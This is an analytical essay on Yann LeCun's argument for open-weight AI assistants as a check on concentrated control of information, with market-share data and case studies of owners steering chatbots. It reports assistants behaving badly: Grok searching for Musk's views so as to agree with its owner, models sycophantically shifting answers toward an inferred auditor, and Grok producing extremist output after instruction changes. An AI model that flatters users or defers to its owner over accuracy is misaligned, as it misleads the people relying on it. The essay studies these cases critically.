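# Open AI platforms as a safeguard against concentrated control of information

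## The argument for open AI assistants, step by step

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks for a user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People now ask assistants many of the questions they used to take to a search engine or a library, and some computer scientists, company heads and officials have begun to worry about who owns the assistants. Yann LeCun has raised this concern for years. He is a Turing Award laureate who was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded. He argues that most of what people read will soon reach them through assistants, and that the underlying models must therefore be open so that many groups can build many different assistants.

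### How one model carries many assistants

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text and gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. The numbers inside the function are its weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit real text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

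Developers work in two phases, as LeCun told the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). First they train a base model, a general model from which they can make more specialised ones. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said the training text is usually about 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to read. Then they fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller body of data to change how it behaves. In one common method, people rate several answers to the same question, and the developer trains a small second model to predict their ratings, then adjusts the main model's weights to favour answers that would score well. The weights therefore come to reflect the raters' tastes and whatever the company told them to look for.

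The case for openness depends on the enormous difference in cost between the two phases. Suppose a base model costs *B* and a round of fine-tuning costs *f*. Then *n* assistants built separately cost *n*(*B* + *f*), while *n* assistants built on one shared base cost *B* + *nf*. A university or a health ministry that could never afford *B* can often afford *f*, provided somebody else has paid *B* and released the weights. Many people already build on released models. Hugging Face (2026), a company whose website hosts models for others to download, counted more than 113,000 derivative models (models that people made by altering an existing one) in the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. That count overstates the variety people actually use, since the 200 most popular models on the site, 0.01 percent of the total, account for 49.6 percent of downloads.

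Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Open-source AI is a stricter standard, which also requires the training code, information about the data and a free licence. LeCun tends to call both "open source". According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of its data that the standard definition requires. The models available to support LeCun's argument today are mostly open-weight.

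### The five steps

LeCun gave a full version of the argument in a keynote in New York on 23 June 2026. Richardson summarised the keynote in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026). The quotations below come from the machine-made transcript that the United Nations published.

1. Assistants come to mediate most access to information. LeCun said that "increasingly AI is mediating all of our interaction with the digital world", and he expects smart glasses to take this further, because an assistant in them will hear and see whatever the wearer does.
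2. A few firms control the assistants. He described proprietary systems from "a handful of companies on the West Coast of the US and China".
3. No assistant is unbiased, so its owner's slant reaches its users. "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system."
4. Open platforms let others build assistants with other languages, values and politics. Once an open base model exists, a company, a government or a charity can "fine-tune it for their own purpose".
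5. The danger of concentration exceeds the danger of open release. He called the feared misuses "very, very widely overstated", and a ban on open models "extremely dangerous for democracy and human culture in general".

In steps 1 to 3, LeCun describes a harm. In step 4 he proposes a remedy, and in step 5 he claims that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A reader can accept the harm and still doubt the remedy. LeCun also assumes, without saying so, that a slanted assistant changes what its users think, and if it doesn't, the problem in step 3 is only a nuisance.

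On LeCun's account, the slant described in step 3 can reach the public even if the owner has no political aim. In the Fridman interview, the two men discussed Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. LeCun said that bias is in the eye of the beholder, so no engineering could remove it to everyone's satisfaction. He argued that a big company has to avoid offending its customers, so it tunes its product towards what they will accept, and any push in one direction looks like bias to somebody else. He did not blame the engineers' politics.

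Step 4 depends on open platforms staying close to closed ones in quality. LeCun calls open platforms "the only way" to get a wide choice of assistants, because most countries lack the money or the people to build a good model of their own. But he also grants that people will use the best system available. An open platform that lags well behind the closed ones would then protect few people, however many assistants others built on it. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag at about four months, with closed models in the top four places of one widely used index and open ones in the next four.

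Step 5 relies on a low estimate of what language models can do. LeCun told the UN audience that these models almost never produce information that isn't already in a textbook or library, except in mathematics and coding, where he thinks they can invent a little. This exception is awkward for the argument because breaking into a computer system is largely a matter of code.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

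In the 2024 interview, LeCun saw the threat as three companies on the American West Coast and the remedy as Llama, the family of models that his then employer, Meta, gave away. For example, he said that a founder of the Indian firm Infosys was paying for a version of Llama 2 that would speak all 22 of India's official languages, and that a former colleague, Moustapha Cissé, wanted models in the local languages of Senegal so that people with no doctor nearby could get medical information. When Fridman asked how a company could afford to give its models away, LeCun answered that Meta earns its money from advertising and business customers and loses nothing by sharing the base model.

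By December 2024, when he addressed the Security Council, he had two conditions for diversity: base models must be free and open source, and many data centres around the world must train them together. He still praised Meta as a leader and said people had downloaded Llama 650 million times and published 85,000 models derived from it.

In a July 2025 talk, transcribed in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun added China to the list of places where control might concentrate. He also predicted that one or two open platforms would dominate, much as the Linux operating system does on servers, with a few proprietary models serving niches. Each region would keep its data at home and help train the shared model by exchanging weights.

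LeCun told the UN in 2026 that he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in the shared-training plan, but that it "didn't quite fly". He now pursues it through Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit. At VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, the journalist Steven Levy remarked that people no longer look to Meta to carry the torch for open models. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun replied with a pun on PyTorch, the programming library that Meta gave away.

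In 2024, step 4 rested on one company's belief that openness did it no harm, and within two years that company had changed course. Nobody can recall the Llama weights that people already have, but a platform also needs new versions, and no licence obliges a firm to release them. The leading open models now come from Chinese laboratories, so the remedy for concentration depends heavily on one of the two countries that LeCun names as the source of that concentration.

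LeCun's earlier talks had hardly touched on a form of control that appeared in June 2026, when a government cut off access to AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reported that Washington had told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. LeCun attacked the block at VivaTech, as Kitson reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). At the UN the following week, Sergio Gago, technology chief of the data company Cloudera, said that institutions which thought they had bought a capability had in fact rented permission to use it. This worry doesn't depend on any claim about bias. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps it whatever a supplier or a foreign government decides, which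 is a reason for openness even for someone who finds step 3 unconvincing.

### The comparison with a diverse press

LeCun says people need a wide variety of assistants for the same reason they need a wide variety of newspapers. The comparison fits step 3 well because no newspaper is neutral. Democracies rely on having several newspapers with different owners and leanings, rather than trying to produce a neutral one, so nobody has to rule on which is right.

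The newspaper comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one LeCun draws. A country gets a varied press when many people own newspapers, and no publisher has to hand its archive to a rival. Taken strictly, the comparison is a case for many independent assistants, open or closed. LeCun seems to see this. When Fridman summed up the position as open source being better, LeCun corrected him, saying that diversity is better and open source enables it. Diversity depends on open source because base models are expensive to train. If training one cost about as much as launching a newspaper, twenty owners could provide that diversity with closed assistants.

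A newspaper also publishes one text to all its readers, so a rival editor or a politician can buy a copy and point to the offending sentence. An assistant answers each person in private and generates a new answer each time, so a slant may show up only across thousands of conversations that no outsider sees together. Open weights partly solve this problem, because a researcher can run the model and ask it the same question a thousand times with small variations. But a company that builds an assistant on an open model can add its own fine-tuning and hidden instructions, which the researcher does not have.

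Two assistants built on the same base model may also be less independent than two newspapers with separate newsrooms, because the assistants share nearly all of their training. They may be more like local papers that print the same news agency's stories under different names.

Fridman raised the opposite fear, that left and right would each choose a model to their taste and drift further apart. LeCun replied that assistants need some limits, as free speech does, and that every open system could carry a minimum set of guardrails. This answer addresses dangerous content but does not really address division, and the comparison with the press does not help because partisan newspapers also divide people.

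### The comparison with internet software

In the late 1990s, anyone who wanted to start a website had to buy machines from companies such as Sun Microsystems or Hewlett-Packard and run those companies' proprietary software. By the early 2000s, ordinary hardware running open-source software, mainly Linux, had replaced these systems. LeCun expects open systems to replace proprietary ones in AI too, because they are cheaper, more secure and easier to run on one's own premises. He calls this outcome inevitable, but he also asks governments to speed it up.

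Some of the market does behave as he predicts. Mozilla's report used figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, and found that eight of the ten models handling the most text there in August 2026 had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models at will and are probably more likely than anyone else to leave a closed one, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public, who open an app and type.

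The economics differ too. Programmers could write Linux in pieces on their own computers, and a copy costs next to nothing. A base model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and somebody has to pay again for each generation. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the same meeting that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power available for training AI. Open software also depended on more than its licences. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* credits its success to a small core with standard interfaces, which let people add to a system without asking permission. It notes that OpenOffice, which was open in name but built as a single block, never attracted much of a community. A file of weights looks more like OpenOffice, because a volunteer cannot find the line responsible for one bias and send in a correction.

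The comparison is weakest on the question of who controls information. Open software came to run most servers, but a few companies, including Google and Facebook, used those servers to build services that rank and filter much of what people read. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that the free-software movement set out to liberate computer users but ended up liberating developers. LeCun's example of the mobile phone supports this. Most phones run Android, an open-source operating system, but outside China most Android phones come with Google's search engine and app store preinstalled. An open platform guarantees a choice to people who build assistants, but their users get one only if somebody builds alternatives and people find them.

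The two comparisons are also in tension. The press comparison implies a need for many independent sources, while the software comparison implies that one or two platforms will underlie all assistants, as LeCun forecast in 2025. He reconciles them by arguing that diversity can come from fine-tuning many assistants from one common base model. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether fine-tuning can make assistants differ in the ways that matter, or whether they keep the base model's tendencies.

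### Who else holds the view

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes much the same case. In July 2026 he warned of trouble if AI becomes the playground of four or five giants, according to Begeek's *Pourquoi l’IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer du moment* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, prefers the precedent of the web browser, where volunteers working in the open kept a single firm from controlling how people reached the web. This is arguably a better parallel than servers, since people use a browser directly, as they do an assistant. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reported that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with LeCun's keynote.

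Several of these advocates have something to gain. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and LeCun was working for the company behind Llama when he first presented it as the answer. They may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People with the opposite interest share at least the fear of concentration. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, voiced it in August 2026, as Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

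The main objection is that anyone who downloads a powerful model can remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons, and the developer cannot recall it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) shares LeCun's fear of control by a few firms but rejects unconditional openness because of these dangers, and calls instead for a research commons with enough funding to compete.

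## Measuring how much information passes through a few assistants

LeCun's argument starts from two claims, that assistants mediate most access to information and that a few firms control the assistants. Most of the evidence on the first claim comes from surveys that count how many people use assistants, but the claim is about the share of everything people look up. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month and Google three hundred counts as a user of both, so survey figures tend to overstate the importance of assistants.

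### Who asks assistants, and about what

Forty-nine percent of American adults use chatbots, the usual survey word for assistants, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people that February. In August 2024, 33 percent said they had ever used one. That earlier question also counted people who had stopped using chatbots, so the real growth was probably larger. Of all adults in the 2026 survey, 42 percent use a chatbot to search for information, 20 percent for medical advice and 13 percent for news. Pew's list of uses did not include politics.

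Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026*, using the same survey, that roughly seven in ten people who don't use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year, mostly because they aren't interested. They also found that about three quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot.

Assistants have gained the most ground in health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95 percent find the answers at least somewhat helpful. The overall share was 20 percent in February, but much of the increase is probably due to the change in questions, since people recall more uses when asked about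 eight reasons than when asked a single question.

The Digital News Report, an annual survey whose 2026 edition covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, is the largest source on the use of assistants for news (Reuters Institute, 2026). Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* puts weekly use for news at 10 percent, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent of people call AI their main source of news. By comparison, 54 percent get news from social media and video networks, 52 percent from television and 51 percent from news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Press Gazette noted that the use of assistants for news is not rising in Britain and the United States. When a big story breaks, 1 percent of Americans turn first to a chatbot and 28 percent to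 a search engine, according to a December 2025 Pew poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*.

Each week, 16 percent of people who are very left-wing and 15 percent of those who are very right-wing use assistants for news, which is the closest available measure of political use. Reuters Institute attributes these rates to the two groups' greater interest in news in general. If LeCun is mainly worried about democracy, these small percentages are the most relevant figures.

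Web traffic data can help check survey answers. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counted visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in 37 countries, counting a person who visited all three only once. The average share of the population visiting these sites rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026. In Singapore it rose from 36 to 63 percent. The method leaves out people who use only the phone apps, so the true figures are higher.

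### Answers inside the search page

People can get an AI-written answer without opening an assistant. For some searches, Google puts short summaries, called AI Overviews, above its list of links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that a version of Gemini writes them from pages that Google's ordinary ranking system finds. In Pew's February survey, 60 percent of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots, and another 10 percent weren't sure.

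Estimates of how many searches produce an AI summary vary widely. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found one on about 18 percent of Google searches. SparkToro, a market-research firm, put the share above 20 percent, according to Search Engine Land. *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, puts it above 43 percent in the United States. The 18 percent figure seems to rest on the oldest searches, which may explain part of the spread. The gap between SparkToro and Similarweb is harder to explain, because SparkToro used Similarweb's data for its 2026 study. The share can't be estimated much more precisely than a fifth to two fifths of searches.

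Google limits the effect on news by turning off AI Overviews for many searches about breaking stories and linking to original reporting instead. Summaries still appear for background questions about the same events.

### How often people go on to the source

Users rarely open the sources an assistant cites, so its owner's slant matters more than it would if they always did. In the study that reported the 18 percent figure, people clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on 1 percent of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an Overview.

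That comparison cannot show that the summary caused the drop. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that people would have settled from the results page anyway. Pew published a study of 68,879 searches with the same pattern in July 2025, and Google called the queries unrepresentative, PPC Land reported. An experiment avoids the problem of simple questions. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes one that Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users over two weeks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that in a randomised experiment of this kind, clicks on ordinary results fell by 38 percent and searches with no click rose by 33 percent, while users were no more satisfied. The fall from 15 to 8 percent in the observational study is a 47 percent drop, so the summaries seem to have caused most of it.

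It is less clear whether searches in general are ending without a click more often. SparkToro found that 68 percent of American Google searches ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60 percent in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026). But Datos, which tracks browsing on desktop computers, found that the American share fell from 24.5 percent in December 2025 to 22.4 percent in March 2026, PPC Land reported. The two sets of figures are so far apart that they must use different definitions, and Datos's exclusion of phones probably matters too.

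Standalone assistants often give users no links to click. Similarweb found that only 6.8 percent of American ChatGPT prompts produced citations in May 2026, up from 1.6 percent in June 2025. Many prompts, such as a request to tidy up an email, don't call for a source.

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news story. Four percent said they always or often do so from an assistant, compared with 19 percent from search and 17 percent from social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9 percent use assistants for news, so nearly half of those users say they always or often click through. However, these users follow the news closely and are describing their own habits, and the click data give some reason to doubt their answers.

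### Concentration among the apps

A few firms could control any of four layers: the base model, the assistant app, the search index that supplies recent facts, and the device or browser that determines which assistant comes up first. The best data available are on the app layer.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

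With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and *n* firms of equal size score 10,000/*n*. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold that falls between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (about 1,667).

PPC Land reported Similarweb's June 2026 count of visits to assistant websites, with data up to 26 May. ChatGPT had 52.7 percent of visits, which contributes 2,777 points and exceeds the threshold on its own. Gemini's 27.3 percent adds 745, Claude's 8.9 percent adds 79, and DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity together add 30, for a total of 3,631. A year earlier, when ChatGPT had 76.4 percent, the total was 5,962.

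Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) has the latest full set of shares, which are for October and also based on Similarweb's estimates. It counts only seven assistants, so its shares are not quite comparable with the June ones, but Momentic's own series goes back to 2025. The last column below shows the formula's results for that series.

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Other four | Index |
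|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 12.0% | 6,352 |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 5,577 |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 4,737 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 9.7% | 3,839 |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 3,918 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 6.9% | 3,968 |

Concentration fell steeply until the spring of 2026 and has risen slowly since. At 3,968, the market is about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal firms. The American figure for October is higher, at 4,458, because ChatGPT has 62.9 percent of visits there.

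The index fell because ChatGPT lost share to two large rivals. The top three assistants together grew from 88 to 93 percent of visits, leaving 7 percent for the other four. ChatGPT's decline is somewhat reassuring for someone worried about a single dominant firm, but LeCun's complaint is about a handful of firms, and by that measure concentration has got slightly worse. Six of the seven assistants are American and the seventh, DeepSeek, is Chinese, much as he describes.

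The seven services don't include Meta AI or the big Chinese assistants, such as Doubao. For the index to drop below 1,800, the missing services would need about a third of all visits, spread over so many firms that their squared shares added almost nothing. One firm with a third of the market would add more than 1,000 points by itself. The market therefore still looks highly concentrated, though the exact index is uncertain.

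### What the traffic counts miss

Counts of website visits leave out phone apps. Sensor Tower, which estimates monthly users, put ChatGPT's share at 46.4 percent in May 2026, Gemini's at 27.7 and Claude's at 10.3, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The squares of those three shares alone add up to 3,026 points, so the result barely changes. The developers' own counts are of little use for calculating shares because OpenAI reports weekly users (1.2 billion), while Alphabet, Google's parent, reports monthly users of the Gemini app (950 million).

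AI answers inside search engines matter far more. Similarweb appears to count only visits to the Gemini website, so it misses every AI Overview. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimated that Americans ask assistants 17 questions for every 100 searches, apps included. About 3 of those questions go to Gemini if its share is the same 16.5 percent as on the web. If 20 to 43 of the 100 searches also show an AI Overview, Americans get roughly 37 to 60 AI answers, and Google supplies roughly 23 to 46 of them.

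On these numbers, Google, not OpenAI, is the largest supplier of AI answers in the United States, with over 60 percent. The index is roughly 4,700 to 6,200, higher than for assistants alone. The calculation treats all searches as Google's and combines sources that count different things, so only the direction of the result is fairly reliable.

Many people also use more than one assistant. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) found in browsing data that about half of participants use language models and around 40 percent of those use several. Nearly everyone uses a search engine as well. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reported a 95 percent overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's. A person who consults two assistants can notice when they disagree, so market shares overstate how much control any one owner has. But OECD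 found that users of the smaller assistants almost always use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini too, so the smaller assistants mainly give people a second opinion.

### The base model, the search index and the default

Market shares by app can hide who made the base model, since four brands may run on only two or three base models. Microsoft's Copilot uses models from OpenAI and from Microsoft itself, and Perplexity sends its users' questions to other companies' models. PPC Land reports that in January 2026 Google and Apple announced a deal that makes Gemini the foundation for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices.

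Open-weight models work against this concentration. Any firm can run one inside its own product, where traffic counts don't capture its use. PPC Land described one advertising-analytics program that lets customers choose between Claude and two models with downloadable weights, Llama and Mistral Large 2. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites research showing that the numbers of open-weight models and their makers have grown faster than those of closed ones since 2023. The number of models is weak evidence of how many people use them, but the OpenRouter figures in Mozilla's report also suggest that developers spread their business widely, with much of it going to Chinese laboratories.

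Businesses also choose differently from the public. MEXC reported that 34.4 percent of companies tracked by the payments firm Ramp use Anthropic and 32.3 percent use OpenAI. Nobody publishes a full set of shares for base models, so a concentration index can't be calculated. The base-model layer is probably the least concentrated of the four, at least for people who build software.

The search index is the most concentrated. In 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly and found that it had handled nearly 90 percent of American queries in 2020, a share worth about 8,000 points. Microsoft's Bing is the main Western alternative, and ChatGPT's search has relied on it in part. Jarboe (2026) reports in *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* that Bing's American web traffic fell by 50 percent in a year while ChatGPT's rose by 48 percent. However,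 the Bing figure counts only people visiting Bing, and an assistant can query Bing's index without sending it any visitors.

The search index matters more when assistants search more often. A Semrush study, reported by MediaPost, found that the share of ChatGPT sessions using live search varied between 15 and 66 percent from late 2024 to early 2026. In the other sessions, ChatGPT answered from the model's weights and what the user had typed. An open base model gives developers who build on it control over this kind of answer, but they still need access to someone's search index for recent information.

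Google, Apple and Microsoft control the defaults on most phones and computers, and Meta controls them inside its own apps. Google has put Gemini into Android, Gmail and Search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes much of Gemini's rise to this integration, including phone notifications that steer searches into Gemini. Similarweb reports that use of Google's AI Overviews, which appear automatically, kept climbing, while use of its AI Mode, which people have to choose, levelled off and then slipped.

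Being the default does not guarantee success. Microsoft built Copilot into Windows and Office, yet Copilot's website gets 0.7 percent of visits, although most people use Copilot inside those programs and web counts don't include them. ChatGPT reached first place even though OpenAI has no operating system. Still, Google is the only company with a strong position at all four layers, and an index calculated for one layer at a time cannot capture that.

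### How much is fact and how much is forecast

The rough US calculation above also gives an estimate for step 1. For every 100 searches and 17 questions to assistants, people get 37 to 60 AI answers, so AI already writes an answer for 32 to 51 percent of what Americans look up. But 30 percent of adults say they don't read the summaries, so a summary that appears on a page may not have influenced anyone.

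Besides looking things up, people get information by scrolling through social media, watching television and reading websites they already know. Datos found that AI tools receive less than 2 percent of desktop web visits in the United States and Europe. When all these sources are counted, the idea that "most access to information" passes through a few assistants is a forecast, and for news it is still far from coming true.

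The measurements may become less reliable before they improve. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a November 2026 usage report that put AI at 76 billion sessions a month but dropped its comparison with search engines as no longer reliable. Search engines now write answers and assistants now search, so the two are becoming harder to distinguish.

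Visits to the seven assistants Momentic tracks were flat from March to September 2026, then reached a record in October, 27 percent higher than a year earlier. If LeCun's forecast comes true soon, it will probably be because Google shows AI answers on more of its results pages, which would not require the half of adults who avoid chatbots to change their habits.

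## Testing whether an assistant's owner can change what people believe

Step 3 of LeCun's argument is that an assistant's slant influences what its users believe. An owner can easily slant an assistant's answers, and several have done so. It is harder to show that those answers change what people believe. In the best experiment so far, the size of the effect varied about tenfold depending on whether the user set out to discuss the subject.

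### Where an owner can steer an answer

An owner can intervene at five or more points between the training text and the reply on the screen.

| Point of control | What the owner can do | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out some texts or add more of others | A lean in the answers, but rarely its cause, since few developers publish their data |
| Fine-tuning | Reward answers that take a preferred line | A lean in the answers, and its cause only if the owner also releases the base model for comparison |
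| Hidden instructions | Add text that the model reads before each conversation | Sudden changes in the answers, and the wording if the owner publishes it or the model repeats it |
| Choice of sources | Favour some websites in live searches | The sources that an answer cites, but not the pages the search passed over |
| Refusals | Block a topic, in the weights or with a separate filter | An outright refusal, by asking; a partial omission is harder to spot |

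Training data and fine-tuning both shape the weights, so someone who sees only the answers usually can't tell which one caused a slant. Hidden instructions, which developers call the system prompt, are the easiest of the three to change, because an employee can add a sentence in plain English that takes effect in every conversation without retraining the model.

The choice of sources can greatly affect an assistant's answers. In October 2026, Tapan Parikh of Cornell University and the design studio Convovo asked two models, with live search on, which candidate to vote for in each of 479 American races. They asked three times per race and told the models not to hedge. 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that chose a major-party candidate, while Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038.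 Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). With search off and the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT. The sources therefore probably explain much of Grok's lean, though supplying the names may also have affected the results. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests.

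The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair complaint about many audits, because auditors usually query a model through the developer interface, while the apps add their own instructions, search tools and memory of the user.

A Princeton team avoided this problem by asking ChatGPT election questions through the accounts of 160 users just before the November midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (the typical distance of a score from the average). That is a tiny shift, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A slant that follows the user is also closer to Fridman's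 fear that left and right will drift apart than to the problem LeCun describes.

The auditor's wording affects the result because models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a hint that the questioner was conservative moved answers to the right about eight times as far as a progressive hint moved them to the left. A single round of questions is therefore unreliable evidence of how an assistant treats its users. Repeating the same questions over months works better, since a sudden change suggests that the owner altered something. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes one such test, which questioned twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024.

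Omissions are the hardest to catch because they leave no false sentence for a voter to complain about. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, reports on an audit by States United, a non-profit, in which ChatGPT made no factual errors about elections but left out the list of candidates in 88.9 percent of answers to questions about candidates for governor. Caution is a more likely motive for these omissions than politics.

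### What xAI did to Grok in 2025

The best-documented cases of steering come from xAI, Musk's company. According to PolitiFact, users discovered in February 2025 that someone had altered Grok not to name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. IT-Online reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which it said "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. If xAI's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told all its users.

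After Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI officially changed the chatbot's instructions over the 4 July weekend. The new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed that Grok's answers had shifted to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that a reply to one user described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

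Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update on 7 July had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted that xAI stressed the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, that is not very reassuring, because it means that text outside the model was enough to produce this behaviour.

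The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions of opinion. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its maker. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, an owner's views can influence an assistant's answers even when nobody intends it.

The New York Times measured the effect of the instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of them. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reported that a version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. Instructions are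 thus a quick but clumsy way to steer a model. Outsiders caught these changes quickly because they were blatant, and the public record leaves out any attempt that nobody noticed.

### Governments steer assistants too

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 turned these rules into a test in which a model had to refuse at least 95 percent of one set of questions and no more than 5 percent of another, which covered subjects such as China's history and political system. The second requirement meant that a model could not refuse every question about China and had to give answers that officials would accept.

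When DeepSeek's app became popular abroad in January 2025, it refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. On some other subjects, users watched it write part of an answer and then delete it. A filter in the app deletes these answers, so anyone who runs the downloaded weights avoids it. But the downloaded weights still contain any censorship the developer trained into them, unless further fine-tuning removes it.

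In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its main example of a dogma that models must not favour was diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only federal purchases, so a developer may sell a different version to everyone else. But keeping two versions costs money, so a firm that wants government contracts has a reason to adjust the model everybody uses. The order lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their hidden instructions or test results to the buyer.

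Either government can influence an assistant without owning it. This supports LeCun's worry about concentration, because an official has to pressure only a few firms to change most of the answers people in a country get. It also weakens his case for open models, because a government like China's can shape an open model before its release.

### How well an assistant persuades when it tries

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

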